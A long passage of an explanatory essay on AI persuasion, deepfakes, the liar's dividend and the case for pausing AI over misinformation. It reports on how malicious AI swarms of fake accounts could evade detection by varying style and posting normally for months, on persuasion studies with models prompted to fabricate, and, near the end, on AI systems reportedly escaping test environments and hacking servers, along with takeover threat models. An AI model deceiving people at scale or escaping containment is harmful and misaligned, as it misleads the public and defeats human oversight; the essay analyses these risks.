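False claims seem to be a by-product of this kind of persuasion, not the reason it works. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. Rand, quoted by Science News, explains that a model asked for endless facts "eventually" runs out of good ones. The result is mildly reassuring, because making a model more truthful would not necessarily make it less persuasive, and an honest campaign would not be at much of a disadvantage.

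However, listeners' own suspicion gives them little protection from false claims. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether the listener suspected lying. Inaccurate claims left people feeling they had learned a lot, just as accurate ones did. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so listeners' exposure to false claims depended largely on which model was deployed.

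In all three countries in the *Nature* study, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. The researchers had told the models to stick to the facts, an instruction that a campaign trying to win would have no particular reason to give.

### Outside the laboratory

Participants in these studies had agreed to talk about politics, and the researchers paid them. A voter who gets an unexpected message from a campaign's chatbot can ignore it. She will also hear from the other side, her family and the news, while participants heard only one persuader for ten minutes and then answered a question on the same subject. Rand describes getting people to engage with a political chatbot as a high bar.

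People may also change their opinions without changing what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated, so they tested behaviour with real money. Participants talked to the AI or to a professional canvasser about Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised donations by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. However, giving away part of a bonus received minutes earlier is easier than changing a vote, and about four and a half months later neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

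Changes in opinion lasted a little better. The same team contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. It is surprising that one short chat with an AI still had an effect after that long, and this counts against the suspicion that participants were only telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear.

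Laboratory studies could understate the effects. Each participant had one or a few conversations, whereas a regular user may have hundreds with the same chatbot. Participants in the 2025 studies also knew they were talking to an AI and could see that it was arguing for something. Psychologist Jacob Teeny told Science News that he worries about subtler persuasion, such as a chatbot mentioning a candidate's favourite dish when asked about dinner, but nobody has measured how a year of this would affect users.

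### Elections

Simon and Altay conclude that AI did not cause a disaster in the 2024 elections, and that politicians' willingness to lie mattered far more than AI did. Nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote that year, and some commentators had predicted disaster, with one warning of a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

The reasons for expecting small effects come mostly from research that predates chatbots. Voters have long-standing loyalties, and campaigns rarely shift them. A review of 40 field experiments put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero. In another study, researchers removed political adverts from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and found no effect on turnout, polarisation or views of the candidates. Campaigns in 2024 also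 made little use of AI's capabilities. A report by a Democratic-aligned group found that most campaign teams used it for chores such as drafting emails.

By late 2026 this last reason no longer held. The December 2025 experiments had also weakened another of Simon and Altay's reasons, that language models were no more persuasive than the best existing messages. Their points about attention and trusted sources have held up better, since a chatbot's skill at argument doesn't affect people who never talk to it.

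The midterms were another test of AI adverts, and Javaid (2026) states the result in the title *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas, and Republicans suffered heavy losses despite running most of the AI adverts. Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) contains the prediction that data collected during this cycle will help target very specific audiences in future, but personalisation had only a tiny benefit in the British experiments, which is a reason to doubt that this will matter much.

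An election result cannot show that the adverts had no effect. Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, and there is no way to observe that outcome. Suppose that five million people vote in a race, and fake videos persuade 10,000 of them to switch from one candidate to the other. The gap changes by 20,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points. Pollsters would not notice this change, because a typical poll of 1,000 people can be wrong by about three points in either direction. But it would change the winner if the candidate who lost those votes would otherwise have won by 15,000.

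Detecting effects this small requires a very large experiment. Simon and Altay discuss one in which 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 adverts over eight months. The researchers found slight effects on turnout, which they could distinguish from zero only because so many people took part. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI-generated falsehoods.

Fakes from rival campaigns could also cancel out in the vote count while leaving voters on both sides misinformed. And a voter may fully believe a fake without changing her vote, because she already disliked its target. The results of 2024 and 2026 do rule out AI content swinging elections by so much that everyone can see it.

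### Correcting false beliefs

The same ability to produce relevant facts quickly can be used against misinformation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a chatbot argue with people who believed in conspiracy theories, and their belief fell considerably. Simon and Altay note that the chatbot did not reduce belief in conspiracies that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, so it was not just making people less suspicious in general. Waldron reports that Rand, Pennycook and colleagues later found that the arguments worked even when people thought a human expert was making them, which suggests that the content persuaded them rather than any special faith in machines. Other researchers have used language models to reduce worries about the HPV vaccine.

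Linegar and colleagues tested "prebunking", which means warning people about a false claim, and explaining what is wrong with it, before they come across it. They used a language model to help write warnings about common American election myths, and voters who read them became less likely to believe the myths. AI could be particularly useful for this because a rumour can spread faster than an election office can write a careful reply.

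These experiments have the same weakness as those on political persuasion, because people who distrust Wikipedia will probably distrust a chatbot too and may never ask it. Corrections could still reach an audience more easily than propaganda, since someone who wants to check a rumour may ask a chatbot already on her phone. The Brennan Center's tests suggest that the chatbot will dispute familiar rumours, but this depends on how companies train their models. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs as well as to abandon them.

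### How large, and in which direction

As a rough calculation, if 2% of voters each had one conversation with a campaign's chatbot a month before an election, the effect on the electorate would be small. In the experiments in the three countries, chatbots immediately shifted the people they were trying to win over by roughly 3 to 10 points on the 100-point rating scale, and about a third of that shift remained after a month. The average shift across all voters would therefore be 0.02 to 0.07 points, even if all of those who used the chatbot started out on the other side. Votes would probably move less than ratings, and a rival's chatbot would offset some of the effect.

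If a chatbot that a quarter of voters already use quietly favoured one candidate, the same effects would produce an average shift of about 0.25 to 0.8 points. That could decide a close election, though there is no evidence that any major chatbot has deliberately favoured a candidate. The share of people exposed matters much more here than a few extra points of persuasiveness.

The best current estimate is that AI-generated falsehoods have changed national votes by well under one percentage point, and quite possibly by almost nothing. It is also unclear whether AI has increased or reduced false beliefs overall. Chatbots tuned to win arguments make more false claims, while ordinary ones seem to talk some people out of false beliefs, and nobody has measured how often each happens. This evidence covers particular beliefs and votes, not any wider loss of trust from people knowing that fakes are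 common.

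## Damage to a society's ability to find out what is true

Epistemic degradation is a lasting loss in a society's ability to find out, agree on and act on what is true. Misinformation can cause it, but it can also happen without anyone coming to believe a falsehood. Suppose a newspaper publishes a genuine recording of a minister asking for a bribe, and half its readers disregard it because software can fake any voice. They no longer treat recordings as evidence, so the minister keeps the job even though they don't believe the minister is innocent.

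A society can also believe something false for a time while its ability to find out the truth is working well. For example, a town may believe a false rumour on Monday and drop it on Tuesday, after the local paper phones the hospital to check.

Persuasion experiments would miss readers who stop caring whether what they read is true, but surveys of trust come closer to measuring this. Trust in news across 48 countries and territories fell to 37% in 2026, the lowest since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015, according to the University of Oxford, though some of that fall may be healthy.

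Felix Simon, who co-wrote the sceptical review of AI and elections, worries more about trust than persuasion. He argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that careless use of AI by governments, parties and newsrooms could do more damage than propaganda, because many people already expect AI to make these institutions worse. AI could also damage public knowledge more directly in at least five ways, some much better supported by evidence than others.

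### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Because convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can call it a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI). The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit to liars the "liar's dividend." According to the Brennan Center, Tesla's lawyers argued that a court should not use Elon Musk's past remarks on the safety of self-driving cars because they could be deepfakes.

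Claiming that a real recording is fake may be useful even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander on trial before an international court who says that a recording of him giving an unlawful order is a voice clone. He can gain a procedural advantage without persuading the judges, presumably because prosecutors must spend time and money proving that the recording is real.

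Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natalia Bueno ran the first experiments on whether politicians benefit from falsely calling a real scandal fake, with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which a politician had said something offensive. Some then saw a statement, invented by the researchers, in which the politician called the story fake. Among those who had read about the incident, the false claim reduced the share who would not support the politician from 44% to about 33% in the first study. Among those who had watched it on video, the false claim usually did not help the politician.

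In the experiments, a plain denial worked about as well as a claim of fakery, which seriously weakens the case for blaming AI for the liar's dividend. Politicians have always been able to say "I never said that", and the experiments don't show that deepfakes have made such denials more effective.

The finding about video may already be out of date. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. They rated the politicians' leadership ability at about 4.2 on a seven-point scale after the false claim and 3.0 after the apology.

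This comparison makes the lie look more effective than it was, since the apology accepted the evidence of drunkenness at work. Only about a sixth of the lie's advantage came from greater doubt about the video. But Grohmann and colleagues found that people who read the lie were more inclined to think the real video was fake. They collected their data in early 2024, when AI video was much less convincing than it is now.

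A case from Sudan suggests that the public's ability to recognise a real recording depends partly on luck. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated, though it was authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked replies and found that 91% distrusted the claim and 2% accepted it. Many people thought AI could not have made a recording with overlapping voices and inside jokes, which was reasonable in 2023 but would not be today.

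Mohamed studied the most-liked replies to a March 2024 deepfake of Sudan's army chief. Most of the people who wrote them distrusted it, but only about a tenth of the reasons they gave concerned AI. Far more concerned the person who had posted it. Judging a recording by who posted it gave the right answer this time, but it would lead people to reject a genuine recording whenever someone they disliked posted it. The most-liked replies are also a poor sample of public opinion, especially during a civil war.

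People can come to doubt what is real even when nobody lies to them. In *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues showed clearly labelled AI-generated videos to some of their 100 participants, then showed everyone videos made by people. Those who had seen the AI videos doubted the real ones more and felt less confident in their own judgement. This is unusually direct evidence that people can become worse at recognising the truth without believing anything false, but the experiment was small and cannot show whether the effect lasts.

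Digital signatures can prove that a recording is genuine, but they also make people less likely to believe genuine recordings that lack them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability listeners assign to a genuine recording being fake. Suppose that 100 scandalous recordings are in circulation, of which 80 are genuine, and nobody can tell which. The dividend on each genuine recording is 20%. If 60 of the genuine ones then carry signatures, the dividend on those falls to zero, but half of the remaining 40 recordings are fake, so the dividend on a genuine unsigned recording rises to 50%. A prison guard who secretly films a beating on an old phone that can't sign recordings would then be less likely to be believed.

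### Fake consensus

People judge a claim partly by how many others seem to accept it. This is usually sensible, as long as the others have made up their own minds. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about some question. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 30 fake accounts are then added and all give the wrong answer, the apparent majority will be right only about 16% of the time, although none of the 101 people has changed their mind.

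In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe how AI could damage a society's ability to find out what is true. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that pursue a shared goal while each keeps its own identity and memory. The accounts vary their wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can operate on several platforms. Platforms catch older networks of fake accounts by looking for similar behaviour. A swarm could avoid detection by giving each account its own slang and posting habits, and it could spend months joining in a community's ordinary conversation before mentioning politics.

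The researchers also note that during Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and that later research found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. AI removes the limits on labour and speed, but a swarm whose posts mostly reach people who already agree with them will not change much either.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) reports that there was still no clear evidence in October 2026 of fully autonomous AI swarms running influence campaigns at scale. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to use AI as an assistant first, and cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, with no detectable loss of credibility. In their study of Africa, they note that only 36% of people there were online in 2025. That limits a swarm's direct reach, but those who are online include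 many of the journalists, officials and religious leaders whom people offline listen to. A fake consensus created online could therefore reach a village by radio, with no sign of where it began.

Most of the evidence that swarms could work comes from simulations. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) describes one in which 80 AI agents argued against the majority view among 200 simulated people. Opposition to capitalism rose by 33%. On feminism, where the simulated consensus was stronger, the agents moved people towards neutrality but did not convert them. Simulated people may be much easier to influence than real people, who can stop using the app.

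Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, ran an experiment with real people. Over 40 rounds, randomly matched pairs described the same abstract shape and saw how similar their descriptions were. When a third of the group were AI agents, the people moved towards the agents' wording more than the agents moved towards theirs, and agreement in the group fell by 23%. When three-quarters were agents, agreement recovered, but around the agents' wording. People at first resisted wording they thought came from AI, then gradually conformed. However, people have little reason to defend a description of a shape, so the results may not apply to subjects they care more about, such as abortion or immigration.

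### Chatbot answers in place of journalism

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters to test four chatbots in mid-2025. Journalists in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers to questions about the news. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common problem, found in 31% of answers, was sources that were missing, wrong or did not support the claim, while 20% of answers had significant problems with accuracy. Chatbots did much better on stable facts, such as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, than on the death toll of a recent earthquake.

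The 45% figure is therefore not the share of answers that were false. The judges also worked for broadcasters that compete with chatbots for audiences, and the free versions they tested are now well over a year old. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen to 37%, from 51% in an earlier round.

Later tests gave better results but measured something narrower. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories, most of them less than a day old (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). The best four were right more than 90% of the time. When the researchers built a subtle mistake into the question, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, and one model accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Real users misremember things, so these lower scores are probably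 a better guide to some conversations than the 90%.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a new benchmark by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, also gives mixed results. Over ten weeks of daily questions, no chatbot repeated the core misinformation on sensitive civic topics, but some presented old figures as current or gave one UK nation's rules as if they applied to all four. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes a subtler problem, in which chatbots get the facts right but lend some legitimacy to conspiracy theories through poor context and judgement.

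Even an accurate chatbot could weaken journalism by drawing away its readers. The EBU and BBC say the Financial Times has reported a 25% to 30% fall in visitors from search engines, and they attribute the threat to AI answers that save people from visiting the original site. Chatbots depend on that original reporting. When Suzgun and colleagues turned off web search, the chatbots' accuracy fell by 31% to 46%. If fewer reporters attend council meetings, chatbots will have less reporting to draw on when someone asks what the council decided.

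It is less clear that chatbots are replacing journalism yet. The share of people who use them for news each week rose from 7% to 10% worldwide in a year, but Press Gazette reports no rise in Britain or the United States. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) describes a survey by the regulator Ofcom in which the BBC still dominated. Newspapers were losing money long before chatbots existed, so it would be hard to tell how much of any further decline was due to AI.

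### Weaker skills

People who let AI find, compare and judge sources for them may get worse at doing it themselves. The best evidence concerns other skills. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave some Turkish high-school students an ordinary chatbot for maths practice. These students did better while they had it, but worse in a later exam without it than students who had never used it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that experienced doctors in Poland detected fewer precancerous growths in unassisted colonoscopies after AI assistance became routine than before, though the doctors' workload or patients may also have changed.

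Maths and colonoscopy are not much like checking a rumour. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* is more relevant. It reports that 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust the answers, and only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. But rarely clicking through is a habit, and it doesn't show that people have lost the ability to check sources. Few newspaper readers ever contacted a reporter's sources either.

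Losing a skill matters most when the tool is wrong or unavailable. Calculators made people worse at long division without making accounts less accurate. A chatbot is less dependable than a calculator because it can be wrong without giving any sign of it, and someone who has never learnt to check sources would have trouble noticing. Researchers have not yet established whether years of heavy use make adults worse at judging evidence.

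### A narrower record

If many people use a few similar models to write and look things up, unusual facts and ways of describing things could disappear. Chen and colleagues saw this on a small scale when groups described shapes. Groups led by humans compared the shapes to things like a sitting rabbit, while groups dominated by agents listed triangles and squares. The share of descriptions that used real-world comparisons fell from 80% to 5%.

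The range of sources behind an answer can also narrow. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, chatbots answered 79% of questions correctly in Hindi, compared with about 90% in the other languages. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The study also found a tendency toward variety, since different chatbots relied on noticeably different sources for the same events.

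The range of information that models reproduce could keep narrowing if companies train new models on text written by old ones. Suppose a rare fact appears in one document in 1,000, and each new model learns only from 1,000 documents written by the last. The fact has about a 37% chance of being missing from the next sample, and after that no later model can recover it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) demonstrated a similar process. Rare material disappeared first, and after several generations the output was close to nonsense.

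Developers can avoid the worst of this fairly simply by keeping the original human data and adding synthetic text to it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models trained this way did not collapse. This preserves what people have already written but does not ensure that anyone will record new rare facts.

Propagandists may also try to corrupt the record. Schroeder and colleagues cite the "Pravda" network, which duplicates pro-Kremlin articles across hundreds of rarely visited websites, apparently so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect them.

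### Why this harm might be special

A society needs shared knowledge to correct its mistakes. Someone has to notice the mistake, others have to accept the evidence, and enough of them have to agree on what to do. Removing leaded petrol took half a century, and it might have taken much longer if people had been able to dismiss every blood test result as AI-generated.

Suppose a country makes five serious policy mistakes a year and takes four years, on average, to correct each one. At any time it is living with about 20 mistakes. If it becomes worse at finding out what is true, and correction takes eight years instead, it will eventually be living with about 40, even if it makes no more mistakes each year. This damage would therefore make pandemics, wars and financial crises worse even if it caused none of them.

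If a society became worse at finding out what is true, its mistakes would last longer, including its mistakes about AI. If a company's model caused a blackout and an employee leaked the logs, the company could claim that someone had faked them with AI. Politicians deciding whether AI was distorting public debate would have to consult that same debate, which might already be distorted. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an online essay, argues that worse collective judgement would make a society more likely to mishandle technologies that could destroy it. However, its rough estimate is that the threat from persuasion is about a tenth as large as the threat from AI systems pursuing their own goals.

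In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions, including manipulation and loss of trust, interact and weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI trying to seize it. Governments and economies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, they have less reason to do so. People who lost economic power would normally try to win it back through politics or public argument, but AI might be weakening their influence there too. If people also became less able to find out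 what is true, regaining power would be harder still, because they would have trouble seeing what was happening and agreeing on a response.

Both arguments are about what could happen, not what has been measured, and they depend on harms making one another worse. But harms can also prompt people to improve their defenses. For example, a wave of voice-cloning fraud might lead banks to adopt checks that also stop older kinds of fraud.

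The argument about correction may also be too broad. Closing a local newspaper, cutting science lessons and ordinary political lying all reduce a society's ability to correct its mistakes, yet few people treat them as steps towards catastrophe. Damage to public knowledge does have wider effects than most harms of the same size, but if the damage is small, those effects might still be small. The argument therefore depends on how much damage AI does and whether it keeps growing.

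### Whether the damage compounds

If AI added five units of damage each year, and people and institutions repaired a fifth of the existing damage, the total would level off at 25 units, where repairs would also come to five a year. But if each unit of damage also lowered the repair rate by half a percentage point, because it affected the journalists, courts and researchers who do the repairing, repairs would never exceed two units a year and the damage would keep growing. Nobody has measured these numbers for a real society. The outcome depends on whether damage weakens repair faster than it prompts more repair.

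The blogger who wrote up the 2023 debate on pausing AI had argued earlier that year that people could adapt. Many strangers already feign friendship with well-known writers to win them over, and the writers mostly cope by listening to people they know or people whom others vouch for. The blogger suggested that online communities could do the same. If puzzles that screen out bots stopped working, Google or Facebook could vouch for accounts with years of normal use, or sites could charge a fee small enough for one person to pay easily but expensive for someone running thousands of bots.

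Anger at being deceived would also discourage the worst deceptions. The blogger said that if a friend of one year turned out to be a chatbot selling Pepsi, he would never buy Pepsi again. He was 95% confident that by 2030 fewer than a tenth of his readers would report that a good friend of over a month had turned out to be a chatbot, or that they strongly suspected it.

In the early 2000s he was among those who expected the internet to spread reason, and that expectation proved so wrong that he was nervous about predicting anything good for online debate. He admitted that some people argue with strangers in bad faith and that he had no good answer for them. He also thought that governments and established institutions might use propaganda bots more effectively than fringe groups, and drown out dissent. That would damage a society's ability to find out what is true even if most of what the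 bots posted was true, because a society often learns of its mistakes from dissenters.

Requiring users to prove they are human also has drawbacks. Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people online have no identity documents, that criminals can hijack verified accounts, and that dissidents and whistleblowers may need anonymity. Platforms also have mixed motives, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money. If users retreat to private groups and well-known names, they will meet fewer bots, but they will also hear less from strangers who know things they don't.

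History gives some support to the optimists. *Risks from AI persuasion* reports its author's impression that most past fears of epistemic decline were wrong, and cites social media, which probably did not increase polarisation. But protecting people from deception is easier than preserving their ability to learn. Someone who distrusts all video won't be fooled by deepfakes, but also can't learn anything from a real video of a massacre.

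People will probably adapt enough to limit the harm from crude fake consensus, because users and communities can easily ignore strangers. The liar's dividend may also level off for recordings that are digitally signed or come from an outlet with a reputation to lose. The loss of journalism looks harder to reverse. Readers may decide they want reliable reporting again, but a town whose newspaper closed five years ago has no reporter who knows the council and no news coverage of what the council has done since.

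## The argument from misinformation to a pause, premise by premise

The people who signed the 2023 letter never explained how a pause would protect anyone from propaganda and untruth. They did offer a general test. According to Fortune, they wanted developers to build more powerful systems only "once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. Few new technologies would pass a test like that, so someone who wants to pause AI because of misinformation needs a more specific argument. The strongest version has five premises:

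1. The harm that AI does by spreading misinformation and damaging public knowledge is grave, or likely enough to be grave that people should act on it.
2. Developing more capable models would add substantially to the harm that existing models already cause.
3. AI differs from earlier technologies, such as printing and radio, in a way that warrants exceptional treatment.
4. A pause would reduce the harm.
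5. No cheaper measure would reduce it as much.

If any of these premises is false, the argument fails. For example, if the harm is terrible but comes entirely from models that people have already downloaded, stopping work on the next model would not prevent it.

Five plausible premises can still make a weak argument. Someone who gives each an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, should think there is only about a 33% chance that all five are. That might be enough to justify a pause if the harm is terrible. The practical questions of whether a pause would work, and whether a less drastic policy would work just as well, only arise if misinformation is grave, further development adds to it and AI deserves special treatment.

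### Whether the harm is grave

AI-generated falsehoods have probably shifted national votes by well under one percentage point, which is hard to call grave unless it decides an election. A lasting loss of a society's ability to find out what is true would be grave, but nobody has shown that AI is causing one.

The argument can easily shift from one of these harms to the other. A campaigner might cite voice-cloning fraud to show that the harm is real, the collapse of public knowledge to show that it is grave, and chatbots that win arguments to show that new models make it worse. All three claims could be true even if no single harm is real, grave and made worse by new models.

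The best case for calling the harm grave therefore rests on probability. A lasting loss of public knowledge would make a society slower to correct its other mistakes, so it could be worth preventing even if it is fairly unlikely. This is reasonable, but it shows only that the harm may be grave, so the argument can conclude only that a pause may be justified.

### What further development adds

The marginal contribution of a step in AI development is the harm that occurs with that step minus the harm that would have occurred without it. If false content causes a country 100 units of harm a year with existing models and 103 with the next generation, the next generation's marginal contribution is three units, because the other 100 would have occurred anyway.

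Existing models can already write endless falsehoods, and nobody can recall the models that people have downloaded. This was true even when the letter came out. In a comment on Aaronson's blog post about the letter, *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the reader Adam Treat noted that the weights of a model called Llama had leaked and that people were running powerful systems on ordinary computers.

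More falsehoods also do little harm if nobody reads them. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of Alex Berenson, who writes skilfully against COVID vaccines. He has already written more than most people would ever read, yet most have read little or nothing by him, and a million chatbots imitating him would not change that. They could tailor the arguments to groups such as parents or liberals, but the blogger expected the gains from this to run out quickly. Once ten people are pitching the same claim to different audiences, another hundred may not add much.

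How far this is true depends on how people come across posts. Suppose a woman reads 100 posts a day, picked at random from 10,000. If 500 of the 10,000 are false, she sees about five false posts a day. If someone adds 9,500 machine-written falsehoods, she sees about 51. But if she reads only accounts she has chosen to follow, and none of them repeats the new material, she sees no more falsehoods. Flooding should therefore do the most damage where readers have little control over what they see, such as in the replies to a popular post.

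Better video, autonomous agents and more persuasive dialogue could all add harm that more text would not. More realistic video adds harm only until viewers can no longer tell it from real footage. Still pictures may have reached that point. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘The Fate of Humanity’ Category*, describes a stunt in which someone posted a real Monet online, said it was an AI imitation, and asked what made it worse than a genuine one. Art lovers complained about its lifeless composition and lack of depth. This wasn't a controlled test, since people who saw nothing wrong had little reason to reply, but it suggests that many viewers were judging the painting by its label.

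Fake video could still become more deceptive in other ways. People often check a suspicious clip by looking for footage of the same event from another angle. A model that could produce six consistent phone recordings of a riot that never happened would defeat that check, even if each recording looked no more realistic than today's fakes.

Agents could get around the limit on attention by contacting readers directly. Astral Codex Ten described hypothetical chatbots that message people privately, pose as friendly strangers and answer each objection to their case against vaccines. In a worse version, half of someone's online friends are secretly bots that are good company for months and occasionally mention a grandmother who died straight after a vaccine. The blogger doubted that this would happen on any scale, partly because people have room for only a few such friends. Propagandists would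 have to compete for those places with everyone else running fake friends, probably including many cryptocurrency scammers.

Aaronson also expected Berenson to argue better than chatbots "for many years", but that prediction now looks wrong, since AI beats elite human debaters at changing people's minds. Two of his readers had anticipated the problem. JimV hoped that an AI would patiently explain vaccines to billions of people one at a time, which no human could do. Phillip replied that an AI able to do that could just as well persuade them to vote for Trump.

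Even so, much of the future growth in persuasiveness could happen without larger training runs, because some changes to existing models raise persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in training compute does.

A pause lasting several model generations, though, would prevent the harm from all of them, so the argument should count their combined harm rather than only each model's marginal contribution. Ten generations could each add too little harm for anyone to notice and still do a lot of harm together, like the shocks from Derek Parfit's thousand torturers. This combined harm is probably small by now for written falsehoods and still images. It could be large for agents that befriend people, but most of the evidence for this is about what such agents could do.

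### Aaronson's four questions

Aaronson wrote his 2023 post during a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. The letter was aimed at OpenAI more than at anyone else, so he had a connection to the dispute, but he said he spoke only for himself and that some people at the company had argued forcefully for slowing down.

He asked the signatories four questions. He also gave the answers he would expect from followers of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had just called in TIME for a complete halt to AI scaling, enforced if necessary by military strikes on computing centres. The right-hand column of the table lists answers that someone worried about misinformation could give, some of them from his readers.

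| Question | Answer from fear of extinction | Answer from fear of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Would your reasons have justified pausing almost any new technology, such as printing, radio, aeroplanes or the internet? | No. AI could become to humans what humans are to orangutans. | No. AI is faster, works at a larger scale and talks to each person individually. |
| Why six months, and not six weeks or six years? | Six months is far too short, but better than nothing. | Governments need time to write rules, perhaps 18 months. |
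| How would anyone know when it was safe to resume, or when pausing had become the greater risk? | When people can explain mathematically why AI won't do anything bad. | When rules cover the dangers that people already know about. |
| Were you calling GPT unimpressive until last week? How can it be both unimpressive and dangerous? | GPT-4 is extremely impressive, which is why it is terrifying. | People may rely on a system that is often wrong. |

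Aaronson thought the argument from extinction was at least consistent, because its conclusions followed from its premises, but he did not find it convincing. He saw too many gaps in the story that began with training GPT-5 and ended with the death of his children, and he could just as easily imagine GPT-5 saving the world from human stupidity.

He was more confused by signatories who both belittled GPT's abilities and scoffed at predictions of an apocalypse. He would have understood them better if they had said that the world should also have paused improving printing presses to avert Europe's religious wars, radio transmitters to prevent the rise of Hitler, and home internet to prevent the election of Donald Trump. They would also have had to say that they trusted governments to foresee the harms and manage the pauses.

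Aaronson wrote that "one actual major human tragedy" caused by a generative AI model might be enough for him to support a pause. A reader, Alexis Hunt, objected that AI would cause few tragedies that anyone could properly attribute to it, but "a lot of statistics", and that this was worse. This is a real weakness in Aaronson's test, since leaded petrol did enormous damage without any single event that would have met it.

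Even a single death can be hard to attribute. Another reader posted a Belgian news report about a man who had killed himself after talking with a chatbot for weeks. Someone else replied that depressed people had also killed themselves after reading certain books, so the cause of such a death was never clear.

Aaronson has since changed his mind about the larger danger. In August 2026, he wrote that AI systems were breaking out of their test environments and hacking into servers, though nobody had died and no infrastructure had been destroyed. The next month, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, he conceded that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilization and that he himself had been wrong (Aaronson, 2026). The tragedy he mentioned in 2023 had not happened, but AI had escaped containment and solved famous mathematical problems, which persuaded him because sceptics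 like him had once said that would be the time to panic.

Aaronson did not call for a pause in that post or mention misinformation. His change of mind therefore supports the argument from loss of control but doesn't affect his objection to the argument from misinformation. He came closest to discussing misinformation in June, when he blamed a revival of hatred towards Jews partly on "the greatest lie-amplification technologies the world has ever seen", though he didn't say which technologies he meant.

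### Comparing AI with printing and radio

Speed is one good reason to treat AI differently. Damian, a reader of Aaronson's post, imagined radio developing as AI had. The first machine uses one vacuum tube and plays music. A month later, a machine with ten tubes picks up signals from anywhere on Earth, and nobody fully understands how. After another month, a machine with a hundred tubes can transcribe the thoughts of animals. Damian would have paused radio if it had developed this way, though not as it actually developed.

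Speed matters for misinformation because people need time to build defences. Libel laws, reputable newspapers and scientific journals took generations to develop after the invention of printing. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that Amodei expected "powerful AI" within one or two years, while governments move slowly. However, the harm doesn't always grow quickly when models improve quickly. Models improved enormously between 2023 and the elections of 2024 and 2026, but neither year's elections produced the disaster some people had predicted.

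The more important difference is that a chatbot can hold a different conversation with each of a million people at once, which no earlier technology could do. A printing press can make thousands of copies of a pamphlet, but the pamphlet can't answer a reader's objections, and a missionary who can answer them visits only a few houses a day. Aaronson's comparison therefore doesn't fully cover AI. It still isn't obvious that this difference warrants a pause, because people have to want the conversation, and a chatbot can also use it to correct false beliefs.

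The argument from loss of control also relies on speed and scale. In *Stop!*, Ralston (2026) begs developers to halt because AI systems will act faster than people can and could multiply into millions of copies, overwhelming any response. Ralston does not mention misinformation, and someone could accept that AI is exceptional for Ralston's reasons and still think its effect on public debate is fairly ordinary.

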